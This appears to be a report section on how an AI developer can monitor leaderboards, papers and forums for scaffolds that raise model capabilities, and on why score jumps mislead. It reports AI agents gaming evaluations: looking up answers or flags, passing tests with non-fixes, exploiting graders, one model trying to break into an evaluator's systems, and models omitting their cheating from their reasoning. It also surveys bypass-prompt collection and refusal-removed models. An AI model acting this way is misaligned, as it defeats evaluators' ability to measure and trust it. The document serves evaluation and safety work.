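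Benchmarks that give partial credit are better for spotting new techniques than pass-or-fail ones. ExploitBench, which Anthropic used on its own models, records how far an agent gets in turning each of 41 real flaws into a working attack. If a new scaffold takes a model from triggering a flaw to partly controlling the program, its score rises, whereas the model would fail a pass-or-fail test both times.

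A benchmark's ceiling also matters less for older models. A scaffold can add at most 3 points to a model that scores 97%, but it could add 20 to one that scores 70%, and the older model may still have many users. The team should therefore track the leaderboard entries for models still in service, whatever their rank.

Organisers increasingly give every model the same scaffold, which makes the comparison between models fair but means that new scaffolds never appear on the leaderboard. Bash Only does this, Vals AI did it for nearly all its entries, and Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on a successor to GAIA, has submitters run a default agent. Leaderboards that still accept any system are harder to interpret but more valuable for monitoring. Companies also publish scores on internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

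### Separating the scaffold from the model

An entry on an open board reports one score for a model and a scaffold together. If a new entry uses both a newer model and a new scaffold, the score doesn't show which one helped, so a team needs to compare two entries that use the same model. On SWE-bench, for instance, subtracting a model's Bash Only score from the score of a more elaborate system built on that model gives a first estimate of what the scaffold added.

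Published pairs of this kind give very different answers:

| Model | Benchmark | One scaffold | Another scaffold | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | GAIA | HAL Generalist: 64.2% | Second scaffold: 35.8% | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-Bench Pro | Codex: 52.1% | Terminus-2: 37.4% | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | MLE-bench | AIDE: 8.7% | MLAB: 0.8% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent: 82.6% | Codex: 76.4% | 6.2 |
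| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | Codex: 54.7% | Terminus-2: 50.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | DrugDiscoveryBench | mini-SWE-agent: 68.7% | Codex: 65.4% | 3.3 |

OpenAI's Codex beat a plain command-line scaffold in the SWE-Bench Pro runs but lost to one in the SWE-bench Verified runs. The Pro figures come from *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation. In the Pro runs, the scaffold also changed the order of the models, with GPT-5.4 mini slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 nano in Terminus-2 and slightly behind it in Codex. Codex's benefit was 4 points on the largest model and more than three times that on the smallest, so a team that looked only at the largest model would have missed the bigger gain.

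Two entries with the same model can differ in more than the scaffold. On the Vals AI board, GPT-5.5 took about seven minutes and $1.36 per task in mini-SWE-agent, but under two minutes and $0.65 in Codex. The lower score in Codex may reflect less computation as much as a worse scaffold. Developers also leave out tasks that do not run on their computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. An agent that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70.0%, but it would score 66.8% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

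The GPT-4o results show why it helps to know how a scaffold works. AIDE's builders designed it for Kaggle competitions, and it keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until the 24 hours run out. Agents in the two general-purpose scaffolds that Chan and colleagues tried often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, and one of these scaffolds, MLAB, tended to fill the model's working memory by opening very long files. A developer could easily add AIDE's repeated prompting to almost any scaffold, even if the rest of the program is useful only for Kaggle.

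Sometimes no matching pair exists. The leading GAIA entry combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025. GPT-5 alone scored 62.8% in one scaffold on GAIA's public questions, but the leading entry answered different questions, so the gap between the two scores is only a rough guide. Monitoring should still pick up results like this, because someone had built a far stronger system out of old models ten months after release. Developers' own tests could miss such a system, since OpenAI and Anthropic could each have tested their own model thoroughly without ever trying it with the other's.

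### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most leaderboards contain matching pairs only by accident. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) set out to produce them deliberately in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and used more than one scaffold on several of the benchmarks. Researchers had previously tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. The project's software, HAL, accepts any agent with a simple standard interface, spreads its tasks over hundreds of virtual machines and records the cost and every call to the model. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

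Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat HAL's general-purpose one. They won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. Its accuracy held up better on the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page. The best three Claude results there all came from models whose scores differed by 19 to 28 points depending on the scaffold. For GPT-4.1 and for o4-mini at high reasoning effort, switching scaffolds changed the score by about a point or less. Each result comes from a single run on 165 questions, so small differences mean little, but a 28-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

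The better scaffold also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI models with SeeAct. Zhang and colleagues had found something similar on Cybench, where a fuller terminal and web search helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o. A monitoring team therefore can't infer from a gain on someone else's model how much, if at all, its own would gain.

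A higher reasoning setting didn't reliably help in HAL's tests, failing to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is consistent with the large gains from bigger token budgets, because HAL's high setting allowed Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, far fewer than the budget experiments did. HAL's result is therefore little evidence of what a patient attacker could get from a much longer run.

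Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Some scores were too high. In eight cases an agent had found the benchmark's answers online, and one customer-service scaffold contained examples from the test, so the researchers dropped its results. Other scores were probably too low. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. On two benchmarks, their final answers broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failures.

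Those failures matter because a new scaffold may raise a score just by removing such obstacles. From the outside this looks like a new technique, but the model already had the ability and earlier testers had under-elicited it. The developer's response is the same in both cases, because its own test may have the same fault. Developers can also look in the logs for techniques to copy. Agents that checked their work with tools were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may not have caused the success, since easier tasks may also be easier to check, but a developer can test this by adding a checking step to its own scaffold.

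HAL leaves out cybersecurity, which is a serious gap for this purpose. Kapoor and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that the cybersecurity benchmarks were hard to connect to their system. A developer worried about cyberattacks can reuse their method but would have to produce the comparisons itself.

### When a difference is larger than chance

Even a clean comparison between two scaffolds can mislead if it covers too few tasks. Take an invented example in which a model solves 310 of 500 tasks with its old scaffold and 355 with a new one. Its success rate rises from 62% to 71%, a gain of 9 percentage points. Treating the tasks as a random sample of similar work, the standard error of the difference is

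√(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.71 × 0.29/500) ≈ 0.030,

or 3.0 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the real gain is probably somewhere between 3 and 15 points. The new scaffold almost certainly helps, but it might help only a little.

Now suppose the model goes from solving 25 tasks to 28 on a benchmark the size of Cybench, which has 40. The gain is 7.5 points, nearly as large as before, but the standard error is about 10.5 points and the interval runs from −13 to +28. The new scaffold could be much better than the old one or considerably worse.

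A team that knows the result for each task can do better, because both scaffolds attempted the same ones. Many tasks are easy enough for both or too hard for either, and these reveal nothing about which scaffold is better. Only the tasks where the results differ count. If the new scaffold alone solves *b* tasks, the old one alone solves *c*, and there are *n* tasks in all, the gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

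√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

In the 500-task example, suppose the new scaffold solves 65 tasks that the old one failed and fails 20 that the old one solved. The gain is still 9 points, but the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the interval narrows to between 5.5 and 12.5 points.

Even with pairing, the gain in the smaller example could easily be due to chance. In the most favourable case, the new scaffold solves three extra tasks and loses none. If the two scaffolds were equally good, all three differences would still favour the same scaffold one time in four. With no losses, the new scaffold would need to solve six extra tasks, a gain of 15 points, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Running each task many times reduces the luck in individual attempts, but 40 tasks are still a small sample of what an attacker might try.

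Picking the best of many entries adds another error. If twenty teams submitted scaffolds no better than the old one, each with a true success rate of 62%, and their results were independent, their scores on 500 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. By luck alone, the best score would beat the true rate by about 4 points on average, or by about 14 points on 40 tasks. The real inflation is smaller because the entries share the same tasks, and some tasks are easy or hard for everyone. Still, anyone who watches only the top of a board will tend to overestimate new techniques, and GAIA's practice of listing the best run makes this worse.

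One simple correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of entries. With twenty entries, the interval has to extend about 3.0 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, and without pairing, the interval around the 9-point gain only just stays above zero. Running the winning scaffold again is a better check. Nobody selected the second result for being high, so luck should be as likely to lower it as to raise it.

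Scale Labs prints error margins beside most scores on its leaderboards. The top three entries for refactoring in SWE Atlas score 59.1%, 56.7% and 54.8%, each with a margin of more than 6 points, so their order means little.

### A procedure for a monitoring team

Most of the work is in keeping good records. For each new entry that uses a model in service, or a close relative of one, the team should record:

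- the exact model version and reasoning setting, and the date of the run, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name;
- the scaffold's name and version, and whether its code is public;
- the limits on tokens, money, time and turns, and what the run actually used;
- the number of tasks attempted, the number of attempts at each, and whether the score is an average or the best result;
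- the result for each task and the logs, where they are available;
- who ran the test, and whether anyone else has checked it.

Ganhotra would add an audit trail for the benchmark, including what reviewers found wrong with its tasks and what the organisers did to prevent leaks. Many entries will lack several of these items. An entry with no stated budget may still be worth following up, but the team shouldn't attribute its score to its scaffold.

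A script could save a copy of each board every week and flag new rows, which a person could review once a month. The copies are useful because organisers change settings, replace benchmarks and archive old results. A quarterly check would be too slow, because the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by an average of 7 points a month, though newer models accounted for much of that. The team should also read the reports that companies publish with new models, because public boards can fall far behind them, as the Cybench listing did when it stayed at 55%.

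Reproducing a technique in-house is cheap enough that the team needn't wait for proof that it works. At the prices Vals AI lists, running GPT-5.5 on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks costs about $680 in mini-SWE-agent and $325 in Codex, so a comparison costs roughly $1,000, and also takes staff time. The strongest candidates for a trial are gains between scaffolds running the same model that remain above zero after the team pairs the results by task and corrects for the number of leaderboard entries. A smaller or less certain gain also deserves a trial if it appears on a cybersecurity or AI research benchmark, or if the technique is general and anyone can download it. For example, a gain of three tasks on Cybench is worth testing because the team can resolve much of the doubt by running both scaffolds ten times. The team can give lower priority to a scaffold full of instructions for one harmless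 benchmark, or to a gain that came entirely from a token budget its own tests already allow.

The team may often find no new entries for models already in service, since builders tend to move on to the latest release. It can then test its own model with a scaffold that helped a newer model or a competitor's. The team should run the old and new scaffolds on the same model version and tasks, with the same budget. If the gain holds up, the team can remove one part of the scaffold at a time to find which part produced it, then add that part to its standard tests even if it discards the rest.

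## Why a leaderboard jump may not be a capability gain

Even a score difference too large to be due to chance may have little to do with what a model can do. A team that uses leaderboards to decide when to re-test a model can end up re-testing unnecessarily because the score rose without any gain in ability. It can also miss a real gain if someone gets the model to do more but the score barely moves. Missed gains are worse for safety, although repeated false alarms may lead the team to ignore the leaderboard.

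A scoring error distorts the comparison between two agents when it helps the new entry more than the old one, or hides a gain that only the new entry has made. If a faulty grader instead gave every agent the same ten undeserved points, the difference between their scores would still be correct.

### Faulty grading

Agent benchmarks mostly rely on software to check the result of an agent's work, and the check can be wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should be able to complete a task if it has the ability in question and not otherwise, and the grader should pass the work if the agent has completed the task and not otherwise. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, MLE-bench,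 GAIA and Cybench. Seven of the ten broke the first condition, seven broke the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The errors reached 100% in relative terms. Some of the largest were:

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score (points) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can alter the tests that grade them | Up to 100 too high | False alarm |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Empty answers pass some tasks | 38 too high | False alarm |
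| KernelBench | Tests use too narrow a range of inputs | 31 too high | False alarm |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 too low | Missed alarm |

τ-bench, a customer-service test, shows how such a fault could distort a comparison. Some of its airline requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes any agent that leaves the booking records alone. An agent that returns nothing therefore scores 38%, which is higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. A new scaffold that merely made a model give up sooner could raise its score.

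Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, where agents attack web applications with known security flaws. The repairs removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. For one type of database attack, the grader searched a log for a particular command but didn't check whether the command had run. This case matters more to a monitoring team than the others because a real gain of 33 points on a cyberattack benchmark would justify an urgent re-test.

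Grading that is too strict causes missed alarms. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in about 82 of these tasks (59.4%). The most common fault was tests that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests require a function name that the description doesn't give, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. If no agent could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be about 84%, and a scaffold that solved them correctly would get no credit.

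The same benchmark can contain errors that lower scores and errors that raise them. In its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found some tests that rejected correct solutions and others that passed incomplete ones. Engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while OpenAI's automated review did so in 4.1%, so even a careful audit leaves some doubt about whether a score is too high or too low.

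Repairing a benchmark can cause a jump in scores. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. On the corrected version, 2.1, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, although their order hardly changed. A team that compared a new agent's score on 2.1 with an old agent's score on 2.0 could mistake the effect of the repair for an improvement in the scaffold.

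### Scores without solutions

Some graders can be fooled completely. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool built to find out which ones. It directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list the weaknesses and write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model taking the test.

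Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, ran BenchJack on ten agent benchmarks and found 219 distinct flaws. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and MLE-bench, without solving a single task. Its success rate on the tenth, AgentBench, was below 90% because that benchmark's environments differ so much from one another.

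These results show that a high score proves little by itself, but they don't show how often a real entry gets its score this way. BenchJack was set up to cheat, whereas most people who submit an agent presumably want one that works. Wang and colleagues cite one real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. Without those answers the score would be about 61%, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying. A 20-point error in a published result is easily large enough to cause a false alarm.

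An organiser's announcement that it has fixed a loophole offers only limited reassurance. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, the original exploits almost entirely stopped working. BenchJack then searched for new exploits and found that the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on those four. On two of them, BenchJack found no remaining exploitable tasks, though some may exist. Some of the other benchmarks need a redesign, for example because the agent and the grader run in the same process.

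### Agents that cheat

An agent may also find a shortcut without being asked to. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its past evaluations for such cases and published the results in late 2025. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it goes against what the evaluator intended, even if the model broke no written rule. Such a solution makes the score misleading whether or not the model understood the evaluator's intent.

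CAISI found several kinds of successful cheating:

- On Cybench, GPT-5 found flags or published solutions online in three cases, and o3 did so in one.
- On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a later version of the code in two cases. In five others, o4-mini passed the tests with changes that would not have fixed the real problem.
- On CVE-Bench, several models produced the required effect on a target server without using the security flaw that the task was about. GPT-4o, for example, overwhelmed one server with data until it stopped responding.

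Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Even a few successes can inflate the score on a small benchmark. If an agent ran each of Cybench's 40 tasks once and looked up three flags, it would gain 7.5 percentage points. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases.

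Newer models also try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports attempts by every model AISI checked on its cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI saw no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. But in an earlier experiment described by CAISI, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that agents could pass only by cheating, and more capable models generally cheated more. A monitoring team therefore can't use a model's general ability to predict how far to trust its scores.

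A result can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR got about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a very wide 95% interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because the exclusion removed all the data for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

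If evaluators count a cheat as a success, they may report a capability gain that didn't happen. They usually count it as a failure, but that can contribute to missing a real gain, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. The only way to find out is to close the loophole and run the task again.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose measuring the effect as

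*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

where *S*(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and *S*(intended) is the score on the same task without it. They examined 2,385 logs from 15 agent benchmarks. Where they had both scores, *G* ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. On a task with a maximum score of 1, a gap of 1.00 means that the shortcut accounted for the entire score. These figures come only from cases with a suitable comparison, so they don't give the average inflation on a leaderboard.

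The agent need not have broken any rule. In one task in the study, an agent was asked for an efficient sorting method and received full marks for reproducing a published solution. A leaderboard comparison depends on whether *G* differs between the old and new scaffolds. It often could, because new scaffolds tend to give a model more tools. CAIS found that agents with unrestricted command-line access could look up existing fixes in a project's version history or on the internet. If a scaffold adds web search, a higher score may come from better research or from finding the answers, and the leaderboard entry looks the same in both cases.

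A cheating agent can still give a developer reason to worry. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that no one could solve it. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, but the attempt failed and did no damage. A success of this kind would be evidence that the model can attack computer systems, even though it wouldn't show that the model can do the assigned task. The monitoring team should pass logs of such attempts to the people who test for that ability instead of just discarding the score.

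### Contamination and fresh tasks

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions end up in a model's training data. It differs from looking up an answer during the test, which a model can do even if it never saw the task in training. SWE-bench is particularly exposed because its tasks come from open-source projects, whose code, release notes and discussions are public, and developers commonly train on public code.

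OpenAI tested whether models had memorized SWE-bench Verified tasks by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to draw out what another model remembered. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

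The highest scores on the benchmark are hard to explain unless the models had some knowledge of this kind. Vals AI recorded a score of 97.0% in September 2026, or about 485 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 failures were among the roughly 82 faulty tasks, the model would still have passed about 67 of them, unless someone had repaired the tests. Memorization is a likely reason, though a strong model might also guess some missing details from a project's conventions.

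Contamination mainly causes false alarms about new models. It is less of a problem when a team compares two scaffolds on an unchanged model, because anything the model has memorised is available to both. It can still contribute to a missed alarm, because a score already raised by memorisation has less room to improve. Scaffolds can also fit a benchmark too closely, since their builders often develop them on SWE-bench tasks. Such a scaffold may do well on those tasks and badly on others, even if the model never saw the SWE-bench tasks in training.

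In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) try to avoid these problems by steadily adding new tasks. Their software collects resolved bug reports from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, along with the change that fixed each bug. A language model works out how to install the project. The software then runs the project's tests and keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the fix and passes afterwards, and the fix breaks none of the others. By the time of the paper, this process had produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, and the benchmark used 294 of them. Each task has a date, so the leaderboard can mark results that include tasks older than the model.

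The organisers run every model themselves, five times, with the same prompts and minimal scaffold. DeepSeek's March 2025 version of its V3 model scored 39.7% on the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and the December version scored 35.2%. On tasks from March and April 2025, the two versions scored 21.3% and 21.9%. The gain on the older benchmark therefore looks like a false alarm, although the newer set of tasks was smaller, so chance may account for part of the difference between the benchmarks.

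Both models also scored much lower on the fresh tasks overall, but this is weaker evidence of contamination because automatic selection lets in some tasks with unclear descriptions or no fair solution. Using fresh tasks keeps models from relying on memorized answers, but it can make faulty grading worse.

The fixed scaffold is a larger drawback for a monitoring team because, as on Bash Only, new scaffolds never appear on the board. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that a different scaffold could produce higher scores, and the difference can be large. CAIS found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher with Codex than with the plain Terminus-2 scaffold. In *Benchmarks as Software*, switching from Codex to the same plain scaffold lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. More time per task closed that gap, so Codex had mainly saved time. An attacker with plenty of time might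 not need Codex, but a developer that tested with the plain scaffold and a short time limit would have badly underestimated its model.

A team can avoid this problem by using SWE-rebench as a source of tasks instead of an alarm. The tasks are public, so the team can run its own model on recent ones in both a minimal scaffold and the new scaffold. If the new scaffold also scores higher on those tasks, memorised answers and tuning on old tasks are unlikely to be the reason.

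### Benchmarks near their ceiling

When a benchmark is nearly saturated, monitors can miss a large improvement in an agent because its score changes only slightly. Suppose a technique halves the number of tasks an agent fails. An agent that solved 60% of tasks would rise to 80%, while one that solved 96% would rise only to 98%. On 500 tasks, without pairing the results by task, the standard error is about 2.8 points for the first gain and 1.1 for the second. The 20-point gain is about seven times its standard error, but the 2-point gain is less than twice its standard error, so a team could reasonably dismiss it as chance. The technique could not raise a score of 100%, which Claude models have reached on Cybench.

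The highest score a model can legitimately reach on a benchmark can be well below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. The slowdown led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. With about 82 faulty tasks, the best score may have been only about 3 points below the legitimate limit, rather than the apparent 19. OpenAI stopped reporting the score because of the faulty tests and the contamination.

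CAIS said it moved its tracking to SWE-Bench Pro because models were approaching the ceiling of earlier benchmarks. Before OpenAI withdrew its support for that benchmark, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Changing benchmarks also breaks the record that a team needs to compare new entries with old ones.

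A nearly saturated leaderboard can also cause false alarms. The remaining unsolved tasks are more likely than the rest to have faulty tests, so an agent that suddenly passes several of them may have memorized the answers or found a loophole. A rise from 95% to 97% is therefore harder to interpret than a rise from 60% to 62%.

### Checking a jump

The best way to catch cheating is to read the transcripts, which record each step an agent took. Some organisers now make this easier. Terminal-Bench requires transcripts for every successful attempt and gives no credit for solutions found online. The SWE-bench team publishes the logs of its leaderboard entries, which let others check how the version-history loophole had affected past results.

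Reading long transcripts takes time, so evaluators increasingly use language models to pick out suspicious ones, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard did. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a model reviewer that flags too much and having people check what it finds. The reviewers worked better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what to look for. CAISI also averages the judgements of several models to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes.

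Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. A review therefore has to cover the agent's actions as well as its explanations. Even then, a transcript may look normal when a model writes out a solution it memorised in training.

Held-out tasks, which the team keeps private or collects after the model's release, are a better check for memorised answers and over-tuned scaffolds. But a private task can have bad tests too, and fewer people will notice them. Two simple trials catch many of the worst faults: the reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. The second trial would have exposed the problem with τ-bench. Neither trial detects a test that rejects every correct solution except the reference one, so someone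 also needs to read a sample of the failures.

In-house replication lets the team close loopholes before it compares the scaffolds. CAIS hid the projects' version histories from agents and blocked the main code-sharing website. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, while its cybersecurity tests let agents install software and use a short list of approved websites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions after finding that they left out some rules and banned some reasonable research.

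These restrictions can hide a real gain, because a scaffold may help a model mainly by letting it consult technical documentation, and an attacker will have internet access. If the gain disappears offline, the team should repeat the comparison with internet access and read the transcripts of the tasks the agent solved only online. The team can reject a result if the agent looked up the answer, but if it looked up general information and did the rest itself, the gain is real and the developer should include it in its own tests.

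All of these checks are better at catching false alarms than missed gains, because they usually begin with a score that has risen. With a strict test, a fixed scaffold or a saturated leaderboard, a real gain may not raise the score, so the team has nothing to check. The team can reduce that risk by trying promising scaffolds whose scores look unremarkable, but it first has to learn that they exist, and their builders may never submit them to a leaderboard.

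## Watching papers, code repositories and online forums

Techniques that never reach a leaderboard may appear in a forum post, a code repository, a modified model or a paper. A developer that watches all of these can learn of a technique sooner, though the earliest reports usually come with the least evidence that it works.

### What each channel can reveal

Forum users can discover a prompting technique long before researchers publish it, as happened with step-by-step prompting. According to the writer Gwern, players of the text game AI Dungeon and other early users of GPT-3 discovered it in July 2020. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication, but it could often get the answer if the user wrote a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem. Academic groups later rediscovered the technique. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper that named it chain-of-thought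 prompting came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, which was about a year and a half after forum users found the technique.

This example is easy to identify in hindsight, and nobody has counted the forum tricks from 2020 that came to nothing. In an early forum discussion, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, one commenter found the right prompts so hard to write that they "almost quit several times". A monitoring team reading the thread then would have found a promising idea with a few examples, but would have had to measure the effect itself.

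Papers arrive later but include measurements. Many appear first on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. The paper on recursive self-aggregation, for example, names the model and compares its results with those of other models, so a team can quickly judge whether the gain is worth reproducing.

On GitHub, a team can find working scaffolds and see how fast people are adopting them from the number of copies and bookmarks, but searches miss some projects. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes a search by topic labels such as "agent-framework", which the researchers had to supplement with projects they knew only from public reports of security flaws.

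Making a technique easier to use can matter as much as inventing it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks open-weight models that people have modified to stop them refusing requests. New GitHub applications built on such models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the supply of modified models increased most sharply, while the models were becoming easier to install. A team should therefore reassess a known technique when someone turns it into a tool that beginners can use.

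Model-sharing sites are most useful to developers of open-weight models, who cannot observe use directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these developers monitor publicly hosted modified versions of their models. Hugging Face, the main such site, holds about two million models. Software can retrieve each model's creation date, downloads, likes and "trending" score, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Many entries also have a tag naming the original model, which *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses to trace modified versions. But uploaders label their models inconsistently, and Hugging Face gives only total downloads, so *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) had to use daily records of the totals to see trends. It also found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of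 fine-tuned versions, so outside monitors can cover most of this activity by following a few models.

The supply of modified models can change quickly. 10a Labs found that one new tool for removing refusals accounted for 55.5% of new modified models in the month it appeared. The average number of new modified models rose from about 89 a month to 338. Hugging Face's own warnings are an unreliable way to find these models, since *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of them and found that the site had flagged only 16.5%.

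Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, and neither do jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A developer that tested a helpful-only version has already accounted for both, though they still matter to the people responsible for safeguards. A capability team should look first at models that combine removed refusals with some other improvement, such as the 547 merged models that 10a Labs found, since people sometimes merge models to improve their reasoning.

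Forums can also reveal new bypass prompts. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identified 1,405 bypass prompts among 15,140 prompts collected from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Reddit and Discord were the main sources until August 2023. From September 2023, prompt-sharing websites supplied more than 75% of the new bypass prompts, so a team has to keep reviewing which sources it watches.

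### From a forum post to a tested technique

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitoring system for bypass prompts that shows how each step can work. A team looking for capability gains could use much the same process with different search terms.

1. **Collection.** Software checks chosen sources every hour, within each platform's rules. Those rules leave gaps. GitHub, for instance, returns at most 1,000 results per search, so a team has to split broad searches into narrower ones.

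2. **Filtering.** Gasmi and colleagues' system first scores each post against a list of 127 terms, then has a language model judge the posts that pass. A capability team would search for the names of its own models, benchmarks and scaffolds, and for claims of unusually long or difficult tasks.

3. **Removing duplicates.** The system converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and treats two texts as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. This reduced 312 usable items to 198. The team should keep the date of the first copy and a count of the rest, because rapid copying is a sign of uptake.

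4. **Scoring.** Gasmi and colleagues gave equal weight to potential harm, sophistication and popularity. Popularity is a poor guide to a new capability technique, which may have only one user. A better score would reflect which dangerous ability the technique could improve, whether the original tests already included something similar, and how much money and skill it takes to use.

5. **Human review.** In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, two researchers judged each project independently and a third settled disagreements. The same arrangement would suit a capability team, whose reviewers are likely to disagree more often, because it is harder to tell whether a scaffold could help with a cyberattack than whether a prompt is a bypass.

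6. **Replication.** The team tries the technique on its own model. Gasmi and colleagues tested the 198 prompts in 71 variations on nine commercial models, and about 2% of the attempts succeeded. That is a low rate, but each prompt had 639 chances, so it works out at about 13 successes per prompt on average. For a capability technique, the team would compare results with and without it on the same tasks, as it would for a scaffold from a leaderboard.

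Gasmi and colleagues describe a daily stream of 2.1 million posts that yields 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the 352 candidates their five-month study produced. The large figures are therefore poor evidence of how much a working system would find. The smaller sample does at least show where to look. Of its prompts, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from security forums. None came from X, although the system monitored it.

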